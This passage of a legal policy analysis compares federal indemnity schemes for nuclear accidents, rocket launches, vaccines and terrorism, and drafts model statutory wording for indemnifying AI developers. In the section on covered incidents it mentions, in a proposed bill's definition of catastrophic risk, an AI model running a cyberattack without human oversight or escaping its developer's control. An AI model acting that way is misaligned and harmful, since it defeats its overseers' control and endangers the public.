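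Cotter sent most of the material to its plant in Colorado, but some went to a landfill near St. Louis in 1973. In 2012 more than 500 people sued Cotter, Mallinckrodt and others over illnesses and deaths that they blamed on radioactive waste. Cotter settled, and in 2022 it sued the government for $14,961,418.74, the cost of the settlement and its defense.

The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the suit in 2023. It reasoned that Cotter had no contract with Mallinckrodt and that Cotter's handling of the material was too remote from Mallinckrodt's work for the government. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision in *Cotter Corp., N.S.L. v. United States* (2025). Judge Taranto, writing for the court, held that "shall indemnify" gave Cotter a right to sue for money, just as "shall pay" had for the health insurers in *Maine Community*.

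The harder question was whether the indemnity covered a later buyer. The Act's definition of the people indemnified includes "any other person who may be liable." In 1962 Congress narrowed this definition for accidents abroad, to people whose liability came from work connected with a government contract or project, but left it broad for accidents at home. Taranto concluded that Cotter fit the definition.

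Cotter's liability also had to arise "out of or in connection with the contractual activity." Taranto found this plausible because Mallinckrodt's work had created the dangerous material and the government had sold it before Mallinckrodt's contract ended. The court had no basis to conclude that the government could not have foreseen the public's later exposure.

Cotter could also pursue a claim under Mallinckrodt's agreement, although Cotter had never signed it. The agreement covered accidents involving items produced under the contract and provided that the government's obligations would continue after the contract ended. It did not require Cotter to demand payment before suing.

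The Department of Justice objected that this ruling undermined the AEC's power to choose which license holders to indemnify. The AEC had licensed Cotter to handle the material but had declined to indemnify it. That decision would have little effect if an old contractor's indemnity followed the material to every later owner. The objection is reasonable, but when the AEC agreed to cover items produced under the contract, it was trying to sell some of them. An AI indemnity with the same wording might cover a company that bought a model built under a federal contract and then mishandled it.

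On May 26, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Passes on US Challenge to Nuclear Indemnification Ruling* (2026). The Federal Circuit had decided only that the lawsuit could continue, so Cotter still had to prove its claims. No court had awarded Cotter any money nearly eight years after it first agreed to settle with the victims.

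## Indemnity and compensation laws for space launches, vaccines and terrorism

The Price-Anderson Act commits the government to pay for nuclear accidents before Congress has provided the money. Congress handled rockets, emergency vaccines and terrorist attacks differently. A launch company has no right to federal money unless Congress votes to provide it, while an insurer with terrorism losses can collect from an existing appropriation. In 1976, Congress let people injured by the swine flu vaccine sue the United States instead of the manufacturers. In 2005, it gave the makers of emergency medicines immunity from most lawsuits and created a fund for injured patients, which can pay only what Congress puts into it.

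### Rocket launches

Congress passed its first law on commercial launches in 1984. In 1988, to encourage the young industry, it offered launch companies federal help with claims by the public. SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification* recounts this history and notes that Congress has extended the offer many times.

Section 50914 of the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* requires a licensed launch company to first insure itself, or show that it can pay, for the "maximum probable loss" from third-party claims. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches, calculates this figure for each license. Its rules count any third-party loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening, so the insurance should cover all but extremely unlikely accidents. The required amount can't exceed $500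 million for third-party claims or $100 million for damage to government property, according to PolicyRisk's *National and Commercial Space Programs*. It can be lower if insurers worldwide do not offer that much cover at a reasonable price.

Under section 50915 of the U.S. Code, the federal government covers successful third-party claims for death, injury and property damage that exceed the required insurance. The limit for each launch or reentry is $1.5 billion above that insurance, adjusted for inflation since January 1989, or roughly $4 billion at recent prices. The coverage protects the licensed company and its contractors, subcontractors and customers.

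Suppose a rocket hits an oil refinery and causes $3 billion in damage, and the launch company had to carry $300 million in insurance. The insurer would pay the first $300 million, and the other $2.7 billion would fall within the federal layer. If the damage were $6 billion, the federal layer would cover losses only up to a total of about $4.3 billion, and the company would owe the remaining $1.7 billion or so. The Price-Anderson Act caps a nuclear contractor's liability where the federal layer ends, but the launch law has no such cap.

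The government will not pay any part of a claim that results from the licensed company's willful misconduct. But if the company's policy contains an exclusion that is usual for that type of insurance, the Secretary of Transportation can cover the excluded claims from the first dollar, rather than only the amount above the insurance layer.

Payment depends on Congress providing money. The Secretary "shall" arrange payment, but only "to the extent provided in advance in an appropriation law" or to the extent that Congress passes further legislation to carry out a compensation plan. The FAA's rule, *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims* (eCFR), repeats the condition. *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018), a lawyer's post on the space law blog Ground Based Space Matters, puts the word "indemnification" in quotation marks.

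The federal promise to indemnify launch companies is weaker than an ordinary indemnity because payments are subject to appropriations. The payments that health insurers won in *Maine Community* had no such condition. A launch company that owed $2.7 billion and received nothing from the government would therefore have very little basis for a claim in the Court of Federal Claims. The condition also means that the FAA does not violate the Anti-Deficiency Act when it issues a license, because the United States does not yet owe anything. GAO rejected a similar promise in the Stormfury case as a coercive deficiency, but that promise would have let an agency pressure Congress to appropriate money. That objection does not apply when Congress makes the promise itself.

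The law is meant to make Congress consider compensation quickly. If claims are likely to exceed the required insurance, the Secretary must survey the damage and report to Congress. Once a court has indicated that liability may exceed the insurance, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan, including a draft of any legislation needed. The Senate is supposed to consider the plan within 60 days of continuous session. The President's deadline is the same as for nuclear accidents above the Price-Anderson limit, and the Senate procedure is much the same. The section sets no timetable for the House, and the plan needs a joint resolution, so either chamber could still stop it.

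The ceiling on payments rises with inflation, but the paragraph on the President's plan limits the plan to $1.5 billion for a single event and has no inflation adjustment. Read literally, that paragraph lets the President propose only $1.5 billion of the $2.7 billion in the refinery example. Congress could appropriate the rest without a plan, and it may have forgotten to adjust the plan's limit. But a company that has read only the inflation-adjusted ceiling could receive less than half of what it expects.

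Even if Congress provides the money, the Secretary can withhold a payment by certifying that the amount is unreasonable, unless a court has finally decided the claim. The government must also have had notice of the lawsuit and a chance to take part in the defense, and the Secretary must approve any settlement that would use federal money.

Foreign victims might also get compensation through the 1972 Liability Convention, which makes a country that launches a rocket liable for damage the rocket causes on the ground abroad, regardless of fault. A foreign government could therefore seek payment from the United States even if Congress had appropriated no money for the launch company. An American refinery owner could not use the treaty against its own government.

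No launch accident has yet led to a payment from the federal layer, so nobody knows how Congress would respond to a President's plan. The offer was due to end on September 30, 2025, the date in older copies of the statute. SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that the annual defense bill extended it through September 2028, and the bill became law that month. The deadline applies to license applications, not accidents, so a company that submits a complete application in time can remain in the scheme for later launches under that license.

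### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu virus that scientists thought might resemble the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. The next month President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Congress provided the money, but the manufacturers' insurers then refused to cover claims over the vaccine.

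The insurers worried less about a bad batch than about the number of people being vaccinated. If doctors vaccinate tens of millions of people in a few months, many will fall ill soon afterward by coincidence, and an insurer has to pay lawyers to defeat even baseless claims. The law had also become less favorable to manufacturers. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals court held Wyeth liable to a child who caught polio after taking a properly made vaccine, because no one had warned her parents of the risk.

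Without insurance, the manufacturers would not supply the vaccine. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which ran the program, could not lawfully promise them unlimited indemnity in its purchase contracts. Congress was reluctant to act until early August, when a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For a few days it looked as if the pandemic might have begun, though the illness was not flu. Ford signed the National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976, Public Law 94-380, on August 12.

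The law made the United States the only defendant for personal injury or death resulting from a vaccination under the program. It barred claims against the manufacturers, the health agencies that distributed the vaccine and the people who gave it without charge, rather than indemnifying them. An injured person had to file a claim with the government first and could then sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the general statute on negligence by federal employees. Under that act, a judge heard the case without a jury and could not award punitive damages.

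In other ways the injured person was better off than most people who sue the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act normally requires proof that a federal employee did something wrong, and it shields the government from liability for policy decisions. Under the swine flu law, the government took on the manufacturers' liability as well as its own. Claimants could use any theory that state law would have allowed against a manufacturer, including strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence. The government also gave up its defense for policy decisions.

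In return, the law required the purchase contracts to eliminate profit on the swine flu vaccine. The government could also recover its costs from a manufacturer that had been negligent or had broken its contract, so manufacturers were protected only from the cost of innocent accidents and coincidences.

Several claimants argued that Congress could not take away their claims against manufacturers. The Fifth Circuit disagreed and upheld the law in *Ducharme v. Merrill-National Laboratories* (1978), partly because Congress had provided a solvent defendant in the manufacturers' place.

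Making the United States the defendant also solved the funding problem. The Judgment Fund could pay a swine flu claimant after one lawsuit, without a vote in Congress, because the judgment or settlement was against the United States. An indemnified company may have to win a second lawsuit before the fund pays anything. The fund still had its original $100,000 limit when the swine flu program started, but Congress removed the limit in 1977, before the government had resolved most of the claims.

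Vaccinations began on October 1, 1976, and stopped on December 16. By then more than 40 million people had been vaccinated against a pandemic that never came, and doctors had noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations. In 1978 the government announced that claimants with the syndrome would have to prove that the vaccine had caused their illness and what harm they had suffered, but not that anyone had been negligent.

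About 4,000 people filed claims, and about 1,600 lawsuits followed. Claimants sought billions of dollars in total, and the government eventually paid roughly $90 million, a modest sum for a promise with no ceiling. Congress had, however, limited the promise to one vaccine over a short period, and to bodily harm rather than business losses. Nobody could have known the eventual cost in August 1976, and the Treasury would still have had to pay if the syndrome had been ten times as common.

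### Immunity for emergency medicines

Congress addressed the problem again in 2005 with the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, or PREP Act, which protects manufacturers without making the United States the defendant. The Act applies when the Secretary of Health and Human Services declares that a disease or other threat is, or may become, a public health emergency. The declaration names the "covered countermeasures," such as vaccines, drugs, tests and some protective equipment. The United States is then immune from suit under federal and state law, as are the companies that make and distribute the countermeasures, the officials who plan their use and the staff who administer them.

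The immunity covers nearly every kind of loss, including property damage and business interruption. The main exception is a suit for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The claimant must bring it in the federal court in Washington, D.C., and prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. If the misconduct involves something federal drug regulators oversee, the claimant generally can't sue the manufacturer unless the government has already taken enforcement action over it. Very few people will meet all these conditions.

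The Anti-Deficiency Act's limits on indemnities do not apply when an agency declares an emergency under the PREP Act, because the agency is not promising to pay anyone's liabilities. The declaration gives a covered company immunity, so the company should never face a judgment that would need reimbursement. Immunity is therefore the cheapest protection for Congress to give and probably the most reliable for the company. People who would otherwise have won their lawsuits bear the cost.

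Congress created the Covered Countermeasure Process Fund to compensate some of those people. If a countermeasure directly causes death or a serious physical injury, the injured person or their family can file a claim. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which manages the fund, can pay medical costs that no one else covers, part of lost income up to $50,000 a year, and a death benefit. It does not pay for pain and suffering. The shopkeeper whose business closes because of a faulty test has lost the right to sue and cannot claim from the fund.

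The claimant must apply within one year of receiving the countermeasure and show a direct causal link through "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence." Program officials decide the claim. A claimant can ask for reconsideration by a separate panel, but no court may review the outcome. In 1976, by contrast, a judge decided what each claimant should get.

The statute also makes payment depend on Congress. The Secretary "shall" compensate eligible people, but only "after amounts have by law been provided" for the fund. The fund therefore existed in law for years before it had to pay anyone, and an injured person could not have forced Congress to put money into it. If Congress provides nothing, the claimant may sue for willful misconduct without first applying to the fund, but that is little help to someone whose injury was nobody's fault.

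During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress let the health department move money into the fund from its emergency appropriations, and it later gave the program a small appropriation of its own. So far, slow claims handling and a strict standard of proof have limited payments far more than any shortage in the fund. GAO reported in December 2024 that the program had received more than 13,000 claims by June 2024, nearly all of them over COVID-19, compared with about 500 in the ten years before the pandemic. The program had decided roughly a quarter of all claims and found about 3 percent of the decided claims eligible for compensation.

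Payments since the program began totaled about $6.5 million, mostly for injuries from the 2009 H1N1 flu vaccine. Less than $1 million of this went to COVID-19 claims. The first three people compensated for a COVID-19 vaccine injury, in 2023, received less than $5,000 combined.

A low approval rate does not prove that the program is unfair, because some of the rejected claimants had missed the deadline or had no records, and others were probably ill for unrelated reasons. But the swine flu claimants received roughly $90 million after a campaign that vaccinated about 40 million people, while COVID-19 vaccines reached more than 200 million Americans. Much of the difference in compensation must come from the rules, though the vaccines' risks also differed.

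The COVID-19 declaration still protects manufacturers. In December 2024 the Secretary extended it through the end of 2029.

### Terrorism insurance

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers paid very large claims and then began excluding terrorism from their commercial policies. Lenders did not want to finance buildings without cover. In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers and has the Treasury share the losses if an attack is large enough.

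Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, a business with a damaged building claims on its own policy, and its insurer then claims from the Treasury. Someone who did not buy terrorism cover gets nothing. The Act indemnifies a company that victims sue over an attack only indirectly, if the company's liability policy covers the claim.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act provides that the Secretary of the Treasury "shall pay" the federal share, and it contains a standing appropriation of "such sums as may be necessary" to do so. Unlike a launch company, an insurer with a valid claim therefore has both a right to payment and a source of payment.

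But the Secretary must first certify the event as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. One or more individuals must have committed a violent or dangerous act that caused damage in the United States, or to certain American aircraft, ships or missions, as part of an effort to coerce the public or influence the government. A disaster caused by a malfunctioning AI system would not qualify, however large, but an attack by terrorists who used the system might.

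Courts cannot review the Secretary's decision whether to certify an attack. Without certification, an insurer with billions in losses cannot collect, even though a standing appropriation exists to pay claims. The Secretary has not always decided promptly, and the Treasury never announced whether the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing qualified.

Two thresholds keep small attacks out of the program. *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, from the Casualty Actuarial Society, explains that the Treasury Secretary can certify an act only if it causes more than $5 million in property and casualty losses. Even then, the Treasury pays only if the industry's insured losses from certified acts exceed $200 million in the year.

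Each insurer also has a deductible, equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned the year before from the types of commercial insurance that the program covers. Above that, the Treasury pays 80 percent of losses and the insurer pays 20 percent. An insurer that earned $1 billion in these premiums and had $700 million in terrorism losses would pay the first $200 million. The Treasury would pay $400 million of the remaining $500 million, and the insurer would pay the other $100 million, bringing the insurer's total to $300 million.

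The program stops at $100 billion of insured losses in a calendar year. That figure includes the whole industry's losses, even the part insurers pay, so the federal bill would always be lower. Neither the Treasury nor any insurer that has met its deductible owes anything for losses above the limit. If losses exceeded the limit, policyholders would receive only part of their insured losses unless Congress voted to help them.

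The government gets some of its money back through recoupment, a surcharge on commercial insurance policies nationwide. Under the Act, the insurance industry is responsible for losses up to a set retention, which is based on the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years. If the Treasury has paid part of those losses, it must collect 140 percent of what it paid.

Suppose the retention is $50 billion and an attack causes $30 billion in insured losses, of which insurers bear $20 billion and the Treasury $10 billion. The Treasury would have to collect $14 billion from policyholders. If the attack instead caused $90 billion in insured losses, of which insurers bore $40 billion and the Treasury $50 billion, only $10 billion of the Treasury's share would fall below the retention. The Treasury would again have to collect $14 billion, and the Secretary could choose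 whether to recover any of the other $40 billion.

For an attack of moderate size, the program is closer to a loan than a subsidy. The Treasury supplies cash when insurers need it, and businesses that buy insurance repay considerably more than it supplied. Taxpayers bear a net loss only after a very large attack.

The Treasury has never paid a claim under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, because no Secretary has certified an attack. The Act's effect on the insurance market is easier to see from its lapse at the end of 2014, when exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically, according to Office of Senator Mike Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*. Policyholders lost their terrorism cover at once and without notice. The senator was arguing for renewal, so he had a reason to describe the lapse in strong terms,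 but it lasted less than two weeks and insurers had plainly prepared for it.

The program now expires on December 31, 2027. On June 29, 2026, the House passed a bill that would extend it through 2034 (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill*, 2026). The vote was 373 to 15 (IA Magazine, *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*). To address the uncertainty over certification, the bill would require the Treasury to publish a notice within 30 days of an event that it had begun the certification process, and to reach a final decision within 90 days of the notice, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. The minimum loss for certification would rise to $10 million in 2029. A proposed committee amendment would have limited the extension to five years and raised the $200 million threshold to $250 million.

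The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on September 28, 2026. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, reported that it runs until 2034, like the House bill, but that the two bills differ, so one chamber must accept the other's version or both must compromise. The U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would mostly change dates, including moving a deadline for collecting surcharges from 2029 to 2036. Real Estate Roundtable's *Roundtable Weekly* reported that the bill's sponsors had offered the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which was then stalled in the Senate.

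If the two chambers have not agreed by the time the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, both bills will lapse and the next Congress will have to start again, with almost a year left before the program expires. Renewal looks likely, since almost nobody voted against it. Even if the program expired, the Treasury would still have to pay for an attack that happened while the program was in force.

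### Which payments need another vote

The table ranks the laws by how much their payments depend on a later vote in Congress, from most to least. The PREP Act's rank is based on its compensation fund, because its immunity for manufacturers requires no funding.

| Law | Who can claim, and from whom | Limit | Source of the money | Paid so far | Is a later vote needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space launch law | Outsiders with successful claims against the launch company, its contractors or its customers; the government may pay the excess | About $4 billion per launch above the required insurance | A specific appropriation or further legislation | Nothing | Yes, unless Congress has appropriated money in advance |
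| PREP Act | People with serious injuries, or their families, from the compensation fund | No overall limit, but limits on lost income and death benefits | Whatever Congress puts into the fund | About $6.5 million by June 2024, less than $1 million of it for COVID-19 | Yes, if the fund is empty |
| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act | Insurers, from the Treasury | $100 billion in insured losses a year, including the insurers' share | Standing appropriation in the Act | Nothing | No, up to the limit, but the Treasury must certify the attack |
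| Swine flu law of 1976 | Injured people or their families, from the United States | None | Judgment Fund | Roughly $90 million | No |

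## What a law indemnifying AI developers would have to say

No federal law yet indemnifies AI developers as a group, but researchers and insurance specialists have proposed several versions of one. Much of their work concerns how to price the risk and make developers more careful. But whether the government would have to pay a claim depends on questions such as who may sign the promise, how much it could cost, and which account the money would come from.

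### Proposals for federal cover

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed a mandatory federal indemnity for developers of models above a certain size. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, with higher fees for riskier runs. An agency, perhaps the Department of Homeland Security, would estimate how much harm various disasters would do and survey experts on how likely they were. The survey would include the developers, who know their models best but have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would score the answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The agency could also ignore a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee.

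Trout does not explain what would let the agency sign indemnities before Congress provides money, how much the agency could owe, or where the money for claims would come from. The fees would not pay claims, because he would spend them on safety research. They might still make developers more careful, and Trout compares the program to a tax on harmful activity. But if the agency ran the program under ordinary contracting powers, the indemnities it sold would be void. If Congress ordered the agency to indemnify developers and did nothing else, the developers would probably have to sue for their money.

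Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three layers of coverage. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the largest losses. Stetler considers how Congress might authorize the program and which agency might run it, but the abstract gives no dollar limit and no source for the federal money. Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, proposes a program based on the Price-Anderson Act, with a pricing model and government oversight. Her abstract also mentions no limit or appropriation. A close copy of the nuclear law would at least let the government sign agreements before Congress provides the money, but it would leave most claims without an appropriation.

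Two reports from 2026 propose using federal money to cover losses beyond what private money covers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI companies could insure one another through a jointly owned mutual, with the government covering losses above the mutual's limit. In return, the government could demand security measures, disclosures or premiums. Several of the authors work for companies that sell or arrange AI insurance. The report describes the sizes of its coverage layers as illustrative.

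CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop but wait for better data on losses before setting its terms. It says the legislation should define the type of model failure covered, set a minimum loss and name an official to certify the event. It does not specify a federal limit or a source of payment.

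A pending natural disaster bill shows that this gap is easy to fill. According to congress.wiki's *INSURE Act* (2025), property insurers would pay into a national fund every quarter, and the Treasury could issue government-backed bonds if the fund ran short.

### What the pending AI bills offer

The main AI bills of 2026 would regulate developers or make them easier to sue. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its table of contents has no section on indemnity, insurance or compensation. CSIS reports that the draft would provide $100 million a year for the federal center that licenses auditors, but that money would not go to victims.

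In July, Obernolte followed with a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), "to provide for Federal oversight" of the most advanced models. None of its 22 definitions concerns indemnity or compensation, so it is unlikely to offer either.

Later proposals would, if anything, give developers more reason to want an indemnity. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360, in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework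 on catastrophic AI risks the same day. The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who will pay. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse.

Some bills contain a liability shield, which is easy to confuse with an indemnity. The June draft would shield the auditors who inspect developers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. An Ohio bill would go further by presuming that a developer is not liable for a harm if a licensed auditor had verified its system against that type of risk, unless the victim proved serious misconduct.

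A liability shield, like the PREP Act's immunity for manufacturers, reduces what victims can recover and needs no appropriation. If victims had $60 billion in claims and a shield barred half of that amount, they would lose $30 billion and the Treasury would pay nothing. An indemnity for the same half would leave the victims' claims intact and require the Treasury to pay $30 billion.

### What OpenAI's leaders said in November 2025

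Loan guarantees are also a separate subject, although "backstop" can refer to either a loan guarantee or an indemnity. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a backstop would make it cheaper to finance chips and data centers. When the Journal asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she answered "Exactly," according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Later that day she wrote that the word had "muddied the point."

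Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). Republic World (2025) reported that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories but had not formally applied for any.

In the same post, Altman said that when he had called the government the insurer of last resort for AI in an interview, he meant for disasters only a government could handle, such as a huge cyberattack on critical infrastructure. He said he did not think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies. Neither executive had asked for an indemnity against catastrophes.

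The remarks still drew a strong reaction. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI," according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025). Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that other officials said the administration was not considering a financial backstop. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee demanded assurances that taxpayers would not prop up OpenAI or its competitors.

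A loan guarantee pays a lender if the borrower defaults, so the size of the loan limits the government's liability. A catastrophe indemnity pays for harm to outsiders and has no such natural limit. Even if Congress gave an agency the power to guarantee loans for data centers, the agency could not use that power to cover victims' lawsuits.

### The power to sign

A law indemnifying AI developers would first have to authorize an official to promise indemnity. The model wording here gives that authority to the Secretary of Commerce because the FRONTIER Act would put AI oversight in the Commerce Department.

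> The Secretary of Commerce may make indemnity agreements under this section in advance of appropriations, in excess of any appropriation, and without regard to section 1341 of title 31. The Secretary need not record or set aside the maximum amount of an agreement before a covered incident occurs.

The first sentence prevents the agreement from being void under the Anti-Deficiency Act, as subsection (j) of the nuclear law does. It needs to be explicit because, under section 1301(d) of title 31, a law makes an appropriation, or permits a contract that exceeds one, only if it specifically states that it does. A general instruction to "support the insurability of advanced AI" would not be enough.

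The second sentence deals with GAO's 2018 rule that an agency must record the full amount of a capped promise when it signs. Without that sentence, the Commerce Department might have to record $40 billion for every developer that signed an agreement, even though it would probably never pay most of that money.

If the law says "may," the Secretary can refuse a careless developer or insist on safety conditions, but a developer has no right to an indemnity until the Secretary signs. Congress could instead write "shall," as it did for the Energy Department's nuclear contractors, if it wanted every qualifying developer to be indemnified.

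The law should also state that a signed agreement binds the government even if the department has not issued regulations. The procurement clause that GSA uses against unauthorized indemnities makes an exception only if both a statute and the agency's regulations allow the payment.

### Who and what the indemnity covers

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk looks like a convenient starting point. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model doing certain things, such as helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

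Copying the definition would cause problems because Obernolte wrote it to regulate risks before harm occurs. It covers only a "foreseeable and material risk." A developer claiming indemnity under that wording might have to prove that the disaster was foreseeable, which is much of what victims would need to prove negligence. A disaster that nobody foresaw might not qualify. The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's own lawful activity, so a developer whose model failed during that activity might need a separate indemnity.

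An indemnity should describe what happened instead:

> A covered incident is an event, or a series of events with a common cause, in which a listed model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and economic loss.

The words "with a common cause" matter because many customers use the same model. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for more than 80 percent of deployments. If a flaw in one model caused $60 million in losses at each of 1,000 hospitals, the total would be $60 billion, but an indemnity that counted each hospital separately would pay nothing because each hospital's losses would be far below the $1 billion minimum.

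Including the words "economic loss" in the law would prevent a dispute over whether it covers businesses that lose sales without suffering physical damage, such as shops that can't take payments for a week. If Congress decides that these losses are too large to cover, it could leave the words out, but it should do so deliberately.

The agreement would also have to identify the people it protects:

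> An agreement covers the developer and any other person who may be liable for a covered incident involving a model listed in the agreement, including an incident that follows the model's theft or misuse.

If the indemnity protected only the developer, the hospitals' patients could sue the software company that built a medical product on the developer's model. That company might go bankrupt while the federal money went unspent. Congress could instead make the developer the only party that victims may sue. But Trout and colleagues note that this kind of rule typically lets the developer seek reimbursement from others, so the companies could still sue each other.

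"Any other person" is broad, and the Federal Circuit's decision in *Cotter* shows how broadly similar words in the nuclear law can apply. A company might buy a listed model, remove its safeguards and then ask the government to cover its liability for the resulting harm. Congress could prevent this by excluding anyone who knowingly disables a required safeguard. To protect victims, it could still require the government to pay their claims and then recover the money from the company.

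The law should refer to a list of models in each agreement instead of relying only on a computing threshold. Both House bills define an advanced model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise that number but not lower it. As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. Trout's proposal accounts for this by multiplying the number of operations by an estimate of the training method's efficiency. A list is simpler and gives the developer something definite to show a court.

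### Who certifies the disaster

Congress could let courts decide whether an incident meets the definition. If it wants an official to decide first, it should set a deadline and allow an appeal:

> The Secretary shall decide within 90 days of a request whether a covered incident has occurred. If the Secretary misses this deadline, the incident counts as certified. A person claiming under an agreement may ask a court to review a refusal.

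The terrorism insurance law currently has neither safeguard. If an AI indemnity copied that law, an administration that disliked a particular company could refuse certification or delay it indefinitely.

A vague definition can cause as much delay as a reluctant official. CSIS gives the example of Merck, whose insurers refused to pay for damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack because their policies excluded acts of war. The parties settled the dispute, worth about $1.4 billion, in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear it.

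AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) compares ways of triggering payment under catastrophe bonds, in which investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Using a court judgment as the trigger is accurate but slow. Using a measured event, such as a model gaining access to resources above a set limit, is faster but may not match the actual harm. Using an index of industry-wide losses avoids arguments over which company was responsible, but gives each company less reason to be careful.

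The article suggests combining two triggers, so that a measured event moves money into escrow and a court judgment releases it. This would suit a federal indemnity fairly well. Certifying the event early could let the Treasury prepare for claims and pay for emergency medical care while the courts decide what the developer owes. The law would have to authorize those early payments, since an indemnity normally covers only what the developer is liable for.

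### The limit

> The United States shall pay no more than $40 billion for each covered incident, including legal costs, above the financial protection that the agreement requires.

The limit applies to each incident, so five incidents could cost $200 billion. To cap the whole program, Congress would need a second limit, on total payments, that omits the arts indemnity law's phrase "at any one time."

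If Congress wants the indemnity to be unlimited, the law should state that "the amount of this indemnity has no limit." Courts may reach the same result if the law doesn't mention a limit, as the Supreme Court did for the health insurers in *Maine Community*. But the government fought that case up to the Supreme Court, and a developer facing bankruptcy could not wait that long.

The words "financial protection that the agreement requires" determine when federal payments begin. The private market for AI insurance is still small. CSIS reports that specialist policies offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in coverage. AI Frontiers estimates that catastrophe bonds could at first add $350 million to $500 million for the whole industry. If an agreement required $2 billion of protection and a developer could buy only $300 million,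 the developer would have to pay the remaining $1.7 billion itself. The law should therefore let the Secretary lower the requirement when insurers won't sell enough coverage.

A private layer also gives insurers a reason to assess the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found that nuclear insurers put considerable effort into pricing the risk at each reactor site. But policy limits protect those insurers from the largest losses, and AI insurers would likewise have little reason to care whether a disaster caused $5 billion or $50 billion in damage. If Congress wants developers to care about that difference, it has to use the federal fee or the conditions in the agreement.

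### Fees and the appropriation

> The Secretary shall charge each developer a fee based on risk and deposit it in the AI Indemnity Fund. The Secretary may spend the Fund on claims without further appropriation.

Without this wording, the fees would go into the Treasury's general account and the department could not spend them on claims. Congress could spend the fees on safety research, as Trout recommends, but it would then have to fund the whole indemnity with other money.

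The indemnity would need other money anyway, because fees are unlikely to build up a large enough fund. AI Frontiers considers it plausible that five major developers would each pay about $10 million a year for catastrophe bonds. If they paid that amount to the government instead, the fund would take 800 years to reach $40 billion, ignoring interest. Even with total fees of $1 billion a year, it would take 40 years.

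The law therefore has to appropriate the rest:

> Congress appropriates, out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated, the sums necessary to pay claims that the Fund cannot cover. These sums remain available until spent. The United States owes the same amount even if the Fund runs out.

A drafter could easily write that Congress "authorizes" the necessary sums "to be appropriated," but the Treasury could not then pay until Congress passed another law. The last sentence stops the government from arguing that developers had agreed to accept only what the Fund contained.

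### The right to sue

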